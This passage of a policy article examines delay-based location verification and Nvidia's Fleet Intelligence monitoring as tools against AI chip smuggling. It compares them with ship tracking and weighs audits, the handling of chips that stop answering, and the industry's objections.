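None of these can be negative, so any delay beyond the travel time makes the chip seem farther away than it is. If the operator in Johor delayed each reply by 15 milliseconds, the total would rise to 20 milliseconds and the limit to 3,000 kilometres, which would no longer exclude Shenzhen. An operator in Shenzhen, however, cannot cut 17 milliseconds to 5.

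A reply that takes longer than about 133 milliseconds doesn't rule out any location, because no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart. AI Frontiers suggests that such a wide range of possible locations could alert regulators to tampering. Busy networks also cause delay, but an honest operator can overcome this by replying many times, because only the fastest reply counts. If one reply in ten arrives quickly enough and the delays are independent, the chance that 50 replies are all too slow is about 0.5%.

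The method depends on the key staying secret, because a computer in Johor with a copy of the key could answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Forwarding the challenge to Shenzhen would not help a smuggler, since the signal would still have to make the whole journey. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia stores the key on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, which a determined government might have. If every chip has a different key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to repeat the extraction 10,000 times. Stealing many keys at once, for example from where the manufacturer installs them, would be much more damaging.

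IAPS estimates that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers in Google's cloud, so governments may not have to build their own.

### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia already offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence to owners of its data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A program that the customer installs on its servers sends Nvidia data on the GPUs' temperature, power use, faults and workload. The program also collects measurements of each GPU's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The GPU signs these measurements with a certificate stored on the device, and Nvidia checks them daily or on request. This signed check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper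 generation, which includes the H100, gets monitoring without the signed check.

The service estimates a GPU's location from how long messages take to travel between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, according to Reuters reporting cited in PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. The estimate is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address. That may be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but this kind of estimate is weaker than the limit described above. If software treats a longer delay as a sign of a particular place, an operator could move the estimate to the wrong country by adding delay.

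Nvidia's technical description covers the signed firmware check but no timed location test, so it is unclear whether the GPU itself signs the reply that Nvidia times. If the server replies instead, the timing shows where the server is, and Nvidia needs other evidence that the GPU is inside it.

The service was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. By November 2026 Nvidia required it of cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", or specialised AI cloud companies, outside the United States. Nvidia said the service would let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

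Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the central estimate of those smuggled into China in 2024. The new rule also leaves out buyers that are not neoclouds, and a shell company could buy chips without installing the program. Ship tracking likewise misses vessels that never carry AIS.

### Ships and chips side by side

AI Frontiers and Transformer compare delay-based verification with GPS, and Rehman compares chip audits with nuclear inspections. The comparison with ships goes beyond these sources. The table's middle columns describe the two systems, and its last column is inference.

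| | Ships | AI chips | What the comparison suggests (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | AIS and VMS units report the position that a GNSS receiver calculates | A landmark measures the delay itself | Counterfeit GPS signals cannot move a chip, but the test gives an area and not a point |
| Authentication | AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them | The chip signs its reply | Taking a chip's identity requires its key, whereas a ship's number can simply be entered |
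| Silence | VMS rules set deadlines and require manual reports | The July 2025 draft has no rule for a chip that stops answering | A smuggler may prefer silence to a false answer |
| False alarms | About one in seven of the AIS gaps flagged in the global study was probably innocent | No one appears to have published a rate | Regulators need trials before they attach penalties to a failed check |
| Outside sensors | Radar, cameras and radio receivers can find the ship | GPS signals often cannot even enter the building | No satellite can contradict a false reply |
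| Inspection | Patrols board vessels, and ports check them on arrival | Nvidia visits customers, and the bill allows audits | Inspection has to do the work that radar does at sea |

Chips have the clearest advantage over ships in how their position is measured. The *Ginza* could broadcast a false position, but a landmark does not rely on a chip's own report of its location.

### When a chip stops answering

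When a chip stops responding, the reason is as unclear as when a ship's AIS signal stops. The data centre may have lost power, a technician may have changed the network settings, or someone may be smuggling the chip to China. The rule for handling missing responses therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the location measurement. The points below about such a rule are inferences from the rules for ships.

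A chip's failure to respond could be better evidence of evasion than a gap in a ship's AIS signal. Poor satellite reception explains most of the fishing activity hidden by AIS gaps in the northeast Pacific, but a data centre has a permanent connection, and a landmark server can try to reach the chip again every few minutes. A failure to respond is better evidence only if the buyer has a duty to keep the chip reachable. Some buyers will have good reasons to keep their chips off the public internet, and regulators would need to arrange inspections for them in advance.

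When several unrelated ships stop transmitting at once, interference is a likely cause. But chips in one building share a power supply and a network, so if a thousand of them stop responding together, the cause could be a power cut or a theft. Later response times would help distinguish the two. After a power cut, the same chips should respond with about the same delays as before, while smuggled chips would respond too slowly or not at all.

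The deadline for a reply can be longer for chips than for vessels, because a vessel can fish in a closed area and leave within hours, while a smuggled chip remains useful for years. A regulator that waits a week loses little, provided somebody then investigates. Pacific tuna vessels may fish for 30 days with a broken VMS unit, but that would be too long for chips, because the buyer could use the time to dissolve the company.

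Regulators would also have to decide who must explain a missing reply. The US fisheries rule for the Northeast puts that burden on the vessel's owner. The reporting duty in the July 2025 draft is weaker, because it begins only when an exporter obtains "credible information" of diversion or tampering. An exporter could argue that a missing reply doesn't meet that standard. But the draft lets Commerce require the information it needs to keep a record of each chip's location and user, so Commerce might be able to close this gap by regulation.

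Suppose landmarks monitor 100,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 1,000. If all the diverted chips stop responding, and 2% of the other 99,000 also miss the deadline, BIS has 2,980 unresponsive chips to investigate, about two-thirds of which were not diverted. Chips sit together in racks, so one visit could account for hundreds, whereas investigating each chip separately would be unmanageable.

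The penalty is harder to design. A captain whose VMS unit has failed may have to return to port, but a chip that stops reporting its location keeps working, because the draft does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. Fining the buyer achieves little if the buyer was a shell company, as shadow fleet investigators have found. Commerce could instead restrict further licences for the distributor or manufacturer, which will still be in business and want to sell more chips.

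Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans further legislation that would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate, checked before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the check also covered location, a chip that didn't report where it was would be much less useful to a smuggler. But a licence that a server can refuse looks much like a kill switch, which many foreign customers would not accept.

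### Looking inside the building

Radar images exposed the *Tivy Gold*'s false positions. By contrast, a satellite can photograph a data centre and perhaps its cooling equipment, but it cannot identify the chips inside. If someone copies a chip's key and uses it to send false replies, no outside sensor can detect them, so an inspector has to go inside.

Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, criticises the bill for requiring only "periodic" audits. An operator who knows the date can prepare the building, which is why nuclear inspectors come at random or at very short notice. The criticism is sound, and random selection would also make audits cheap. If 5% of the chips in a data centre are missing, an inspector who checks 60 places chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, whereas an operator who chose the places could hide every gap.

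An inspector could also have each selected chip sign a new challenge on the spot. This would show that the hardware in the rack holds the same key used to answer the landmark. Serial numbers on the casing would be weaker evidence, since smugglers already relabel chips.

Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there. These visits are useful, but Nvidia has a conflict of interest in policing its own customers, much as ship registries do in policing the ships they register. BIS could reduce this conflict by choosing some of the sites itself.

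### The industry's objections

The chip industry's main public objection is that the technology is not ready. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Others have pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years.

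Supporters reply that no new design is needed. The chips already have a key and a network connection, so Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, thinks an update would not be much work. IAPS suggests the update might cost less than $1 million and the system could be running within six months. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill asks. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because it shows that Nvidia can estimate locations across a large fleet. The association is right that testing is still needed, since Fleet Intelligence does not establish that the method withstands an operator trying to defeat it.

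Security is a more serious concern. Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are safe, and Nvidia has replied that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors and that adding either would be a bad idea. Critics also compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal to give the government access to encrypted communications.

Delay-based verification needs neither a kill switch nor access to a customer's data. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says it would not reveal a chip's exact location. That is true of the timed reply, which discloses much less than the workload and fault data that Fleet Intelligence collects. Still, any function that responds to outside messages gives attackers something new to probe. The July 2025 draft would require Commerce to study whether additional mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities, and Nvidia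 has published its monitoring program's code so that customers can inspect it.

Nvidia also worries that if the US government can track American chips, foreign customers will stop trusting them and buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Supporters argue that verification could increase sales, because Washington would have less reason to refuse exports to countries where smuggling is a risk. One reseller's reaction supports this argument. Richard Rudometkin, whose company International Computer Concepts sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that it would gladly adopt the tool if this helped customers get approval. He was more concerned that new licensing rules would slow honest buyers. Nvidia has also decided to make the tool compulsory for some foreign customers, which weakens its argument about trust,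 though a company's condition of sale may alarm a foreign government less than an American law.

### Where the comparison fails

A trawler has to enter a closed area to fish there, but a company in China can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The chip would pass every location check because it would be in its licensed location. BIS issued rules in November 2026 to restrict this kind of remote access. The rules also require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Enforcing the remote-access rules depends on knowing who rents the computing power, which distance measurements can't show.

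Other differences make chips easier to monitor. Ships have to move, so investigators must separate suspicious voyages from ordinary ones. A licensed chip normally stays in one building, so investigators only need to check that it is still in the permitted area. The few chip manufacturers can also add a signed location check to each new generation, whereas AIS has to remain compatible with equipment already at sea. However, chips that smugglers have already moved would remain outside the system, because their owners have no reason to install an update that exposes them.

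Chip tracking will also lack the outside scrutiny that open AIS data made possible. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia, and customers use it to answer BIS audits, so the arrangement is closer to VMS than to AIS. Publishing the location of every chip would raise security problems, but BIS could still publish how many chips it expects to respond, how many do not, and how many of those its inspectors have found.
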